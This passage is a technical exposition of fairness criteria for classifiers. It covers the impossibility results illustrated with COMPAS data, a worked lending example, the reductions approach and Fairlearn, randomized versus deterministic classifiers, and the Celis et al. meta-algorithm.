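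$$\mathrm{FPR}_i = \frac{b_i}{1-b_i} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}_i}{\mathrm{PPV}_i} \times \mathrm{TPR}_i.$$

ProPublica's counts satisfy the identity TP/FP = (odds of reoffending) × (TPR/FPR). For black defendants, the odds of reoffending are 1,901/1,795, or 1.06, and TPR/FPR is 1.61. Their product is 1.70, which matches 1,369 true positives divided by 805 false positives. For white defendants, the product is 0.65 × 2.23, or 1.45.

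If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, then by the identity their TPR/FPR ratios must differ. The groups then can't have both equal TPRs and equal FPRs, so predictive parity rules out equalized odds. Conversely, if COMPAS had had the same TPR and FPR for black defendants as it had for white defendants, its PPV would have been 0.70 for black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. A flag would then no longer have indicated roughly the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

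*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's processing left too many reoffenders in the data set, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error hardly affects the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, but it lowers PPV, Northpointe's preferred metric, which depends on the base rate. If the overall TPR stays at 0.63 and the FPR at 0.32, PPV falls from 0.61 to about 0.52.

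Chouldechova's result has exceptions. One is equal base rates, and the one people usually cite is perfect prediction, but it is enough that nobody is wrongly predicted positive. Suppose the lender accepts half of the good applicants in each group and no bad ones. The TPR is 0.5, the FPR is 0 and the PPV is 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates. The argument of Garg and colleagues that only perfect prediction escapes the conflict is therefore slightly too strong. (A classifier that accepts only bad applicants is another exception, of no practical use.)

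The identity shows that some imbalance must exist, but not that it must be large. If both groups had the TPR and PPV that COMPAS achieved for black defendants, 0.72 and 0.63, the FPRs would be 0.45 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. If the TPR and PPV were both 0.90 in each group, the FPRs would be 0.11 and 0.06. More accurate prediction would make the imbalance much smaller, though nobody has shown that reoffending can be predicted that accurately.

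Dropping the demand for equal FPRs or equal TPRs makes other combinations possible. Garg and colleagues work through them for unequal base rates:

| Combination | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equal opportunity | Yes, with unequal FPRs |
| Predictive parity and demographic parity | Yes, if the ratio of TPRs is the inverse of the ratio of base rates |
| Predictive parity, demographic parity and equal opportunity | No, apart from trivial cases |

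In the second row, group A's TPR would have to be half of group B's because its base rate is twice as high. For example, the lender could accept 24 good and 6 bad applicants from each group. Both groups would have a selection rate of 0.30 and a PPV of 0.80, but an applicant who would repay would have a 40% chance of acceptance in group A and an 80% chance in group B. The third row fails even for a perfect predictor, because a perfect predictor's selection rates equal the base rates.

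### The version for scores

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for scores between 0 and 1, before anyone applies a cut-off. Garg and colleagues summarize its three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group with score $s$, a share $s$ are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
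- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The reason takes a few lines. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate $b$. Let $P$ be the average score of the truly positive and $M$ that of the truly negative. Then

$$b = bP + (1-b)M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(1-P) = (1-b)M.$$

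The balance conditions give both groups the same $P$ and $M$. Unless prediction is perfect ($P=1$ and $M=0$), the equation determines $b$, so both groups must have the same base rate. If the lender's scores were calibrated and averaged 0.80 for good applicants in both groups, they would average 0.30 for bad applicants in group A and about 0.09 for bad applicants in group B.

Avoiding false positives is not enough to make a classifier an exception here, because calibration also applies to people with low scores. The balance conditions extend equalized odds to scores. If a score takes only the values 0 and 1, its average is the TPR among the truly positive and the FPR among the truly negative.

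Calibration is close to predictive parity but does not guarantee it. In an example from Garg and colleagues, everyone above the cut-off has a score of either 0.50 or 0.75, and in both groups each score equals the share of people with that score who are actually positive. One group has 20 people with the lower score and 40 with the higher, and the other has 40 and 20. The PPVs are 40/60, or 0.67, and 35/60, or 0.58, because the first group has more people with the higher score.

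### What the impossibility results settle

Chouldechova concluded that Northpointe could not have equalized both of COMPAS's error rates by adjusting the tool, as long as base rates differed and PPVs stayed equal. This counters the suggestion that careless design caused the whole disparity, but it does not show that the tool was fair, because Northpointe could have given up equal PPVs instead.

The consequences depend on what courts do with a flag. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty than others. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty is then longer for black defendants than for white ones, by the difference between the two penalties times the gap in FPR. If a flag meant 30 more days in jail, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days in jail than white ones, despite the similar PPVs. Among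 those who would reoffend, the difference would be 5.9 days. If a flag brings help, such as closer support after prison, the same gaps favor black defendants.

Garg and colleagues give a practical reason to consider predictive parity for loans. Lenders see repayment outcomes only for the applicants they accept, a problem known as selective labels. Those outcomes are enough to calculate PPV but not TPR, which also depends on how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

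### Fixed bounds make the constraint linear

The products that make predictive parity nonlinear disappear if the user fixes a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$ in advance and requires each group's PPV to lie between them. Multiplying by the denominator gives

$$b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i - \ell\left[b_i\,\mathrm{TPR}_i + (1-b_i)\,\mathrm{FPR}_i\right] \ge 0,$$

and the upper bound gives the same expression with $u$ in place of $\ell$ and the inequality reversed. Both are linear, because $\ell$ and $u$ are now just numbers. Celis and colleagues build their algorithm, the first to cover predictive parity with guarantees, on bounds of this kind.

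If we multiply the inequality by the size of the group, each good applicant accepted adds $1-\ell$ to the left side and each bad one accepted subtracts $\ell$. With $\ell = 0.8$, group A's total is 48 × 0.2 − 8 × 0.8 = 3.2, so it passes. Group B's is 18 × 0.2 − 14 × 0.8 = −7.6, so it fails. If the lender rejected ten of the bad applicants it now accepts in group B, the total would rise to 0.4 and the PPV to 18/22, or about 0.82.

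If every group's PPV lies between $\ell$ and $u$, the largest gap is at most $u-\ell$ and the ratio of the lowest to the highest is at least $\ell/u$. But the band's position matters as much as its width. With a band from 0.80 to 0.90, the lender can keep its decisions for group A but must be more selective in group B. If the band runs from 0.50 to 0.60 instead, group B's decisions can stay the same, but the lender must accept more bad applicants in group A. Nobody knows the best position in advance, so an algorithm has to try many and keep the best result.

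Like the limits on ratios, the inequality holds when the lender accepts nobody from a group, so the program needs an extra constraint that keeps the selection rate above zero.

### Meeting three criteria approximately

Since demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity cannot all hold exactly when base rates differ between groups, Jiang and Dobriban allow a small gap in each. Their method first chooses a true positive rate and a false positive rate for each group, then builds a classifier that achieves those rates, rather than searching over classifiers directly.

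The method starts from a trained model that gives each person a probability of being positive. On held-out data, each group's possible cut-offs trace its ROC curve. Randomizing between cut-offs fills in any dents in the curve, and the group can attain any combination of TPR and FPR under the resulting outline. Accuracy and the limits on the selection rate, TPR and FPR are linear in TPR and FPR. For PPV, the method fixes the center of the band and solves a linear program to find the most accurate permitted points. It repeats this for 1,000 centers and keeps the best solution. Jiang and Dobriban prove that searching over centers achieves the same accuracy as limiting the PPV gap directly, apart from error due to the coarseness of the grid.

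The chosen point is often on the outline, where cut-offs alone can reach it. When it lies inside, the method reaches it by replacing some decisions at random, which makes the classifier worse. It chooses the starting cut-offs so that as few decisions as possible change in this way.

The lender can meet a tolerance of 0.05 on selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV together by accepting few applicants. If it accepts 13 good applicants and 1 bad one in group A, and 8 good and 1 bad in group B, the gaps are 0.05 in selection rate, 0.05 in TPR, 0.01 in FPR and 0.04 in PPV. Accepting so few people keeps the selection rates, TPRs and FPRs low in both groups, so they cannot differ by much. But the lender now refuses 69 of its 90 good applicants, and its accuracy falls from 77% to 64.5%.

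Jiang and Dobriban tested the method with that tolerance on two data sets. One covers 5,278 black and white defendants from the COMPAS data. The other, ACSIncome, covers 1,664,500 people from the 2018 American Community Survey and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table shows averages over 50 runs on test data, before and after the adjustment. The false omission rate, which the method did not limit here, is the share of people predicted negative who are actually positive.

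| | COMPAS, two races | ACSIncome, two genders | ACSIncome, five racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.69 |
| Selection gap | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.05 |
| TPR gap | 0.27 → 0.03 | 0.14 → 0.05 | 0.24 → 0.05 |
| FPR gap | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| PPV gap | 0.07 → 0.07 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| False omission gap | 0.03 → 0.15 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
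| Decisions changed at random | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The accuracy losses are 7, 4 and 10 percentage points. They seem to come more from the constraints than from the method, because even the best results chosen with access to the test data were at most one percentage point more accurate.

The PPV gap averaged 0.07 in two of the three tests, above the limit of 0.05, but Jiang and Dobriban count the limit as met because 0.05 is within two standard deviations of the average. On COMPAS, the average gap did not shrink. However, a rival method that enforced only demographic parity raised it to 0.15 on COMPAS and to 0.35 with five racial groups, while losing only one point of accuracy. On these data, satisfying linear criteria alone sacrifices little accuracy but makes predictive parity worse.

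The share of changed decisions also understates the method's effect. With 35% of each data set held out for testing, it amounts to about 110 people for COMPAS and, for ACSIncome, about 11,700 with two groups and 17,500 with five. These counts include only the random changes and leave out everyone whose prediction changed because the method had already moved their group's cut-off. A court would also have to defend using race to set the cut-offs and flagging some defendants at random.

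The false omission gap grew in all three tests, as it would for a lender that rejected most good applicants. Jiang and Dobriban also tried limiting this gap along with the gaps in TPR and PPV. Often no solution met a tolerance of 0.05, so they raised it to 0.10 and dropped the limits on selection rates and FPRs. Accuracy on COMPAS was then 0.65. On ACSIncome with five racial groups, accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.57, and two-thirds of the runs needed slightly looser limits. The selection rates of the highest and lowest groups differed by 0.48.

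## Training under linear constraints by reweighting examples

Accepting a given person changes a linear metric by a fixed amount, so a training algorithm can add that amount to the loss for accepting them. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a method that works with almost any learning algorithm. The method is called a reduction because it turns fair classification into a series of ordinary training problems with weighted examples, which existing software can solve without information about groups or fairness. Unlike Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of a finished classifier, the method needs each person's group only during training.

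### The constraints as a matrix

Agarwal and colleagues write the constraints on a classifier $h$ as

$$M\mu(h) \le c, \qquad \mu_j(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[g_j \mid \mathcal{E}_j\right].$$

Each entry of $\mu(h)$ is the average of a quantity $g_j$ between 0 and 1 over a pool of people $\mathcal{E}_j$. For example, $g_j$ can be the decision itself and $\mathcal{E}_j$ the members of one group. The pool cannot depend on $h$. Each row of $M$ and the matching entry of $c$ together define one constraint.

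Demographic parity with two groups needs three averages: the selection rate of group A, that of group B, and that of everyone together. For the lender these are 0.56, 0.32 and 0.44, and

$$
M\mu(h) =
\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix} 0.56 \\ 0.32 \\ 0.44 \end{bmatrix}
=
\begin{bmatrix} 0.12 \\ -0.12 \\ -0.12 \\ 0.12 \end{bmatrix}.
$$

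Exact parity requires $c = 0$. The lender then violates the first row, because group A's rate is above the overall rate, and the fourth, because group B's rate is below it. If every entry of $c$ is 0.05, each group's rate may differ from the overall rate by up to 0.05, so the two groups' rates may differ by up to 0.10. For the lender, the four-fifths rule is the row $(0.8, -1, 0)$ with a limit of 0.

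Predictive parity doesn't fit the linear form, because it is measured among the people whom $h$ accepts, and that group changes with $h$. Treatment equality doesn't seem to fit either, although Agarwal and colleagues say it does. It requires the same ratio of false negatives to false positives in every group, and multiplying out the ratios leaves products of two rates that both depend on $h$.

### The algorithm

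The method returns a randomized classifier $Q$, which consists of several trained classifiers and a probability for each. For every applicant, $Q$ draws one classifier according to these probabilities and uses its decision. As in the earlier coin-toss examples, the error rate and group rates of $Q$ are weighted averages of its members' rates, so the problem is linear in the probabilities.

To combine accuracy and fairness in one quantity, the method attaches a penalty $\lambda_k \ge 0$ to each constraint:

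$$L(Q, \lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k \left[M\mu(Q) - c\right]_k.$$

The penalties can total at most a fixed budget $B$. The method searches for a saddle point, where no other mixture would lower $L$ and no other penalties would raise it. Each round has five steps.

1. Set the penalties. Every constraint has a running score $\theta_k$, which starts at 0, and its penalty is $\lambda_k = B e^{\theta_k} / (1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j})$.
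2. Compute what it would cost to accept each person in the training data and what it would cost to reject them.
3. Give each person the cheaper decision as a label and the difference between the two costs as a weight, then train the ordinary learner on these data.
4. Add to each $\theta_k$ the new classifier's violation of constraint $k$, multiplied by a learning rate. This is the exponentiated-gradient update. Since the penalty depends on $e^{\theta_k}$, equal additions to the score multiply it by equal factors (before the rescaling to the budget).
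5. Average all the classifiers so far, and stop if $L$ is within a tolerance $\nu$ of a saddle point.

For demographic parity, rejecting a person costs 1 if they are truly positive and 0 otherwise. Accepting a member of group $a$ costs

$$\mathbf{1}\{Y = 0\} + \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'},$$

where $p_a$ is the group's share of the data and $\lambda_a$ is the penalty for a rate that is too high minus the penalty for one that is too low. In the first round these two penalties are equal and cancel, so the first classifier is the one that the learner would have produced without any constraint.

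### One round for the lender

Suppose the first round produces the lender's actual classifier. The people it rejects in group B include 16 with identical features that no other applicant has, and 6 of these 16 would repay. Let the penalty be 0.15 on each of the two violated constraints and 0 on the others. Then $\lambda_A = 0.15$ and $\lambda_B = -0.15$. Each group is half of the data, so the loss for accepting someone is 0.3 higher than usual in group A and 0.3 lower in group B.

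| Applicant | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | New label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 1 | 0.3 | accept | 0.7 |
| Group A, would default | 0 | 1.3 | reject | 1.3 |
| Group B, would repay | 1 | −0.3 | accept | 1.3 |
| Group B, would default | 0 | 0.7 | reject | 0.7 |

Only the weights change, not the labels. An adjustment larger than 1 would change labels too. With an adjustment of 1.2, for example, group A's good applicants would have the label "reject" in the training data, with a weight of 0.2.

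Accepting the 16 applicants now lowers the learner's weighted error. It classifies 6 more people correctly, which removes 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 from the error, and 10 more incorrectly, which adds 10 × 0.7 = 7. With a penalty of 0.10 instead of 0.15, accepting them would remove 7.2 and add 8, so the learner would still reject them.

If nothing else changes, the new classifier selects 48% of group B, and the selection gap falls from 0.24 to 0.08. The lender makes 50 errors instead of 46. Both constraints are still violated by 0.04, so with a learning rate of 2 their scores rise by 0.08, which multiplies $e^{\theta_k}$ by about 1.08. The scores of the two opposite constraints fall by 0.08.

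Suppose the lender allows a gap of 0.10 and these are the only two classifiers available. The best mixture uses the new classifier seven-eighths of the time and the old one the rest of the time. Its gap is exactly 0.10, and it makes 49.5 errors on average.

### What the guarantee covers

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the mixture's error rate exceeds that of the best mixture satisfying the constraints by at most $2\nu$ plus a statistical term, and the mixture violates each constraint by at most $(1+2\nu)/B$ plus another statistical term. For most families of models, the statistical terms shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

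The proof assumes that the training data are a random sample of the population on which the lender will use the classifier, and that the family of models is not flexible enough to fit random noise. It also assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in each round, which practical learners seldom do. Logistic regression, for instance, minimizes a smooth substitute for the number of errors.

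The bounds are loose. The bound on a group's selection rate includes a term of $4/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the group's number of training examples. This term is about 0.013 for a group of 100,000 but 0.4 for the lender's groups of 100, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound on the number of rounds is $16B^2 \ln 5/\nu^2$, or about 2.6 billion when $B = 100$ and $\nu = 0.01$. Fairlearn, the software package that implements the method, stops after 50 rounds by default. It makes more progress in each round by also solving for the best mixture of the classifiers found so far.

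### The 2018 experiments

The original tests used data on income (48,842 people), reoffending (7,918, from COMPAS), passing the bar exam (20,649) and holding a prestigious job in the Netherlands (60,420). Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees on three-quarters of each data set and tested on the rest. They compared their method with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment and with two methods that change the data once, before training. One reweights examples, and the other relabels those near the decision boundary.

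The reductions approach matched or beat the other methods, within statistical uncertainty. One-time reweighting often left a substantial disparity. Hardt and colleagues' adjustment brought the disparity close to zero but sometimes made more errors than the reductions approach did at a similar disparity. Most of the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, with the Dutch data as the main exception. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), who proposed a competing method, later found in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* that the reductions approach consistently had the most competitive trade-off between fairness and accuracy on yes-or-no tasks. Their own method has the advantage of not retraining the classifier repeatedly.

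### Random decisions for identical applicants

Under the lender's mixture, each of the 16 identical applicants has a seven-eighths chance of a loan. On average, two will be refused only because of the random draw, which would be hard to explain to them. They could also apply again and probably succeed. Fixing each applicant's draw would prevent that, but the first refusal would be just as arbitrary.

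One reply is that a deterministic rule can be much less accurate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity accept everyone or no one, and are wrong half the time. In the same example, a randomized classifier satisfies parity with an error rate of 3/8. The lender's case is far less extreme, because accepting all 16 applicants meets the limit on the gap and makes half an error more on average than the mixture.

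Another reply is that a lottery can be the fair way to choose. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome's work on lotteries to argue that some allocations of scarce goods must be random to be fair. The mixture does treat identical people identically in the sense that all 16 applicants get equal chances. But this argument is strongest when there isn't enough for everyone with an equal claim, as with donated organs. The lender could accept all 16 applicants, and it randomizes only to avoid a fraction of an error.

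Deterministic cut-offs can treat similar people differently, since two applicants who differ by one point can fall on opposite sides. A randomized rule can let the chance of acceptance rise gradually instead. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) tested such rules on FICO credit data. The ratio of the difference in treatment to the difference between applicants fell from 3.16 to 0.56, but the F1 score, which combines PPV and TPR, fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The reductions method isn't designed to produce this smoothness, and a mixture of a few classifiers can still have abrupt steps.

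Andrew Cotter, Maya Gupta and Harikrishna Narasimhan devised a procedure that turns a trained randomized classifier into a deterministic one with nearly the same overall rates. However, *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) explains that this procedure typically gives similar people very different predictions, so trivial differences in features decide what was previously left to chance. The paper's alternative assigns decisions with a hash function that usually gives similar people the same value.

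With two groups, a developer can avoid randomized classifiers by using a simple search, which Agarwal and colleagues tested. For demographic parity, the cost adjustment for one group determines the adjustment for the other, so the developer can try a range of values, train one classifier for each, and keep the best. On test data, these deterministic classifiers performed very much like the mixtures. The objection to randomization is therefore easy to meet with two groups, and anyone who deploys a randomized classifier in that case should have to explain why. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it too computationally demanding.

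### The generalized method of 2026

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extended the method to more than two classes and to several criteria at once. Demographic parity now means that the classifier puts the same share of each group into every class. The four-row matrix above repeats once per class for demographic parity, and once per pair of true and predicted classes for equalized odds. A task with four classes and two groups therefore has 16 rows for demographic parity and 64 for equalized odds. A "combined parity" version enforces both sets of constraints. Since the two criteria conflict when base rates differ, this version can only be a compromise within the permitted tolerance.

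The experiments used ten-fold cross-validation on ten data sets, mainly with logistic regression as the learner. On the three binary tasks, the single-criterion versions are the same as the 2018 method. The "class recall gap" below is the largest difference between groups in the share of a true class that the classifier identifies correctly.

| Data | Version | Selection gap | Class recall gap | Accuracy |
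|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (30,940 people, by sex) | No constraint | 0.185 | 0.140 | 0.836 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.817 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 0.822 |
| | Combined | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.829 |
| COMPAS (6,167 people, by race) | No constraint | 0.174 | 0.102 | 0.675 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.041 | 0.061 | 0.665 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.047 | 0.032 | 0.667 |
| | Combined | 0.063 | 0.038 | 0.670 |
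| German credit (1,000 people, by sex) | No constraint | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.752 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.742 |
| | Equalized odds | 0.155 | 0.139 | 0.748 |
| | Combined | 0.155 | 0.116 | 0.746 |

On the Adult data, enforcing demographic parity alone nearly doubled the class recall gap. Boubekraoui and colleagues conclude that the combined version reduces bias more consistently than either single criterion. Their averages support this against demographic parity but not against equalized odds, which also reduced every gap they measured on all three data sets. (The German credit results vary so much between folds that they say little either way.)

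The next table shows the seven tasks with more than two classes, before and after training with the equalized-odds version, which did best overall.

| Data (groups) | Largest gap in predicted shares | Class recall gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive choice (religion) | 0.117 → 0.048 | 0.217 → 0.154 | 0.606 → 0.605 |
| Crime rates of communities (race) | 0.382 → 0.296 | 0.519 → 0.393 | 0.474 → 0.447 |
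| Drug use (race) | 0.213 → 0.194 | 0.359 → 0.324 | 0.687 → 0.692 |
| Law school admission (gender) | 0.083 → 0.047 | 0.105 → 0.078 | 0.666 → 0.688 |
| Obesity (age) | 0.050 → 0.063 | 0.573 → 0.368 | 0.668 → 0.648 |
| Parkinson's severity (age) | 0.214 → 0.131 | 0.352 → 0.156 | 0.473 → 0.479 |
| Wine quality (type of wine) | 0.115 → 0.024 | 0.155 → 0.058 | 0.454 → 0.464 |

The gaps mostly shrank with little or no loss of accuracy, but some of these tests are weak. In the wine data, the most common class makes up 45.3% of the examples, so always predicting that class would be about as accurate as the original classifier and would leave no gap. The gain in accuracy on the law school data is also odd, since a constraint can't improve a classifier that is already the most accurate in its family. Logistic regression probably hadn't found the most accurate classifier, although the 2018 guarantee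 assumes that it does.

The study also compared the new method with two others on multi-class tasks. Blackbox, which adjusts a finished classifier, did worse throughout. DEMV, which rebalances the training data, was more competitive. In two-thirds of the comparisons, at least one version of the new method beat DEMV on fairness or F1 without doing worse on the other, though the new method had three versions and DEMV only one. DEMV did better when the learner was a random forest, and the new method did better when it was XGBoost, a form of boosted trees. The new method took about 6 to 10 seconds to train on a laptop, compared with 2 for plain logistic regression.

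### Its place in Fairlearn

Boubekraoui and colleagues built their code on Fairlearn, which began as an implementation of the 2018 method. Fairlearn contained only that method up to version 0.2, and version 0.3 added grid search and a tool for adjusting thresholds. The 2018 method is now a class called ExponentiatedGradient, which accepts any learner that can use example weights. Fairlearn 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*. IBM's toolkit AIF360 also offers the method by wrapping Fairlearn's code (AIF360's *demo exponentiated gradient reduction*).

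The randomness may surprise users who expect an ordinary classifier. Fairlearn's documentation warns that predicting twice on the same data can give different answers, and that this is intended. A fitted model stores its component classifiers and their probabilities, so a developer can calculate each applicant's chance of acceptance and see how many decisions depend on the random draw.

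## The Celis et al. algorithm and its test on income data

The reductions method trains a classifier many times and usually returns a random mixture. Celis and colleagues instead estimate some probabilities once and compute a deterministic rule from them. They call their method a meta-algorithm because the user chooses the metric. It covers all eleven metrics in their survey and has three steps:

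1. Estimate from the training data how features, groups and labels are distributed.
2. Replace the required ratio $\tau$ with a series of problems that each put fixed bounds on every group's rate, and find the most accurate classifier for each problem.
3. Return whichever of these classifiers has the lowest estimated error.

### From one ratio to eighty pairs of bounds

The user wants the lowest group rate to be at least $\tau$ times the highest. For a metric such as PPV this is not a linear constraint, but fixed bounds are, so the algorithm tries many positions for the bounds. With a precision of $\varepsilon$ it solves $\tau/\varepsilon$ problems (rounded up), and the $n$th one requires

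$$(n-1)\,\varepsilon \;\le\; q_i(f) \;\le\; n\varepsilon/\tau \qquad \text{for every group } i.$$

With $\tau = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, there are 80 problems. The first keeps all rates between 0 and 0.0125, the thirtieth between 0.29 and 0.375, and the last between 0.79 and 1.

This is enough because the most accurate classifier that satisfies the ratio always fits within the bounds of one of the problems. If its lowest group rate is 0.293, for example, its highest is at most 0.293/0.8, or 0.366, so it fits within the bounds of the thirtieth problem, and the solution to that problem must be at least as accurate. (If the lowest rate is above 0.8, the last problem covers it.) Any classifier within one of the 80 pairs of bounds also has a lowest rate of at least 0.8 times the highest, minus 0.01. The algorithm therefore loses no accuracy and misses the required ratio by at most the slack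 $\varepsilon$.

That slack is harmless at ordinary rates, since 0.29 and 0.375 still have a ratio of 0.77. At very low rates it allows a ratio of 0, just as a limit on the difference does. Preventing this would require a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 already means solving 800 problems.

The algorithm handles a limit on the difference between groups the same way. For a permitted gap of 0.05, there are 95 problems, and the thirtieth has bounds of 0.29 and 0.35. With several metrics, the numbers of problems multiply, so requiring a ratio of 0.8 on two metrics takes 80 × 80 = 6,400 problems.

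### A score for each person

When the metric is linear, the solution to each bounded problem has a simple form. Let $\psi_i(x)$ be the weight on $f(x)$ in the additive form of group $i$'s rate, so that $q_i(f) = \alpha_0^{(i)} + \mathbb{E}_X[\psi_i(X) f(X)]$. The error rate is also additive and equals $\pi + \mathbb{E}_X[(1-2\eta(X))f(X)]$, where $\pi$ is the base rate of the whole population.

Let $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ be the bounds for group $i$. We attach a penalty $\zeta_i \ge 0$ to falling below the lower bound and a penalty $\nu_i \ge 0$ to exceeding the upper one, and minimize

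$$\Pr[f \neq Y] + \sum_i \zeta_i\left(\ell_i - q_i(f)\right) + \sum_i \nu_i\left(q_i(f) - u_i\right).$$

Only the difference between a group's two penalties affects whom to accept, so one multiplier per group, $\lambda_i = (\zeta_i - \nu_i)/2$, can replace them. Collecting everything that multiplies $f$ gives

$$\pi - 2\,\mathbb{E}_X\left[s_\lambda(X)\, f(X)\right] + \text{terms without } f, \qquad s_\lambda(x) = \eta(x) - 0.5 + \sum_i \lambda_i \psi_i(x).$$

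This is smallest when the classifier accepts everyone with a positive score $s_\lambda(x)$ and rejects everyone with a negative one. If all the multipliers are zero, the rule accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be truly positive. A positive $\lambda_i$ raises the scores of people whose acceptance would increase group $i$'s rate, and a negative one lowers them.

Suppose the lender's classifier does not take group as an input, the two groups are of equal size, and 30% of the applicants with certain features are in group A and 70% in group B. For selection rates, $\psi_A$ is then 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and $\psi_B$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. With $\lambda_A = -0.05$ and $\lambda_B = 0.05$, these applicants get a bonus of 0.04, so the lender accepts them if their chance of repaying is above 46% instead of 50%. If the classifier did take group as an input, the same multipliers would put the cut-off at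 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson had already found this form of classifier for the selection rate and the TPR, but not how to compute the multipliers. Celis and colleagues do that by substituting the rule back into the objective, which leaves a problem in $\lambda$ alone:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\max(s_\lambda(X), 0)\right] + \sum_i \left(\alpha_0^{(i)} - u_i\right)\lambda_i + \sum_i (u_i - \ell_i)\max(\lambda_i, 0).$$

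The function is convex, so standard methods that move downhill step by step will find its minimum. Its slope in $\lambda_i$ is group $i$'s current rate minus the lower bound when $\lambda_i$ is positive, or minus the upper bound when $\lambda_i$ is negative. Moving downhill therefore raises a group's multiplier while its rate is too low and lowers the multiplier while the rate is too high. The algorithm can estimate the slope from one randomly drawn person at a time instead of computing it over the whole population. The bound on the number of steps grows as the smallest relevant pool shrinks, for example when a group has few truly positive members.

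For a linear-fractional metric, the bound appears in the weights, so the effect of accepting a person depends on which bound applies. The two penalties therefore no longer merge, and each group needs two multipliers.

The score also shows how much the constraints reduce accuracy. Reversing the best unconstrained decision for one person adds $2|\eta(x) - 0.5|$ errors on average, so constraints add few errors when they mostly reverse decisions where $\eta(x)$ is near 0.5. For the 16 identical applicants in the reweighting example, who each had a 6/16 chance of repaying, a reversal adds 0.25 errors per person.

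### One program instead of eighty

If the metric is linear, the required ratio is already a set of linear constraints, so there is no need to guess at bounds. In an appendix, Celis and colleagues give a direct method that solves a single convex program and has no slack $\varepsilon$. But it uses a multiplier for every ordered pair of groups, so ten groups need 90 multipliers, while the bounded problems need ten each. It also cannot handle PPV. With two groups and a linear metric, the direct method seems clearly better, since both methods use two multipliers but the direct method solves one program instead of 80.

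### When scores tie

Celis and colleagues state that there is always some $\lambda$ for which the rule "accept if the score is above zero" is the most accurate classifier within the bounds. This is false when many people have a score of exactly zero.

Suppose every applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and the features reveal nothing about repayment or group. If the bounds require a selection rate of exactly 0.5, no $\lambda$ satisfies them, because all applicants have the same score and the rule accepts everyone or no one. The lender could satisfy them with another classifier, such as a coin toss for each applicant or a rule that accepts even application numbers. Either would be wrong half the time.

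The proof starts with randomized classifiers and correctly shows that the best one accepts people with positive scores and rejects people with negative scores. It then switches to the deterministic rule without covering people whose score is zero. Accepting or rejecting them doesn't change the penalized objective, but it does change their group's rate, so the deterministic rule may break the bounds.

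This can happen in the lender's data too. Take the forty-fifth of the 80 problems, with bounds of 0.44 and 0.5625 on the selection rate, and let the classifier see the group. Group A's rate of 0.56 is within the bounds, but group B's 0.32 is too low. If the 16 identical applicants are next in line, the convex program sets $\lambda_B$ to 0.0625, which gives them a score of

$$0.375 - 0.5 + 2 \times 0.0625 = 0.$$

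The rule then rejects all 16, and group B's rate stays at 0.32. The best randomized classifier accepts each of them with probability 3/4, which raises the rate to exactly 0.44. A slightly higher $\lambda_B$ would accept all 16 and also satisfy the bounds, with one more error on average, but the program does not return that value.

Zeng and colleagues supply the missing case. They start from a generalized version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical tests. In that lemma, the best rule may accept people on the boundary with any probability between 0 and 1, provided that the constraints hold. They use deterministic rules only under the assumption that the chance of being truly positive and the weight function both have probability densities, which is meant to rule out ties. Without it, for example when the features are discrete, they conclude that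 the optimal classifiers "must be carefully randomized". (Read literally, the assumption excludes demographic parity, whose weight function has a single value in each group, but there a density for the chance of being truly positive is enough.)

With many continuous features, exact ties are rare, so the gap in the proof hardly matters. It matters more for a lender that sorts applicants into a few risk categories.

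### What the guarantee depends on

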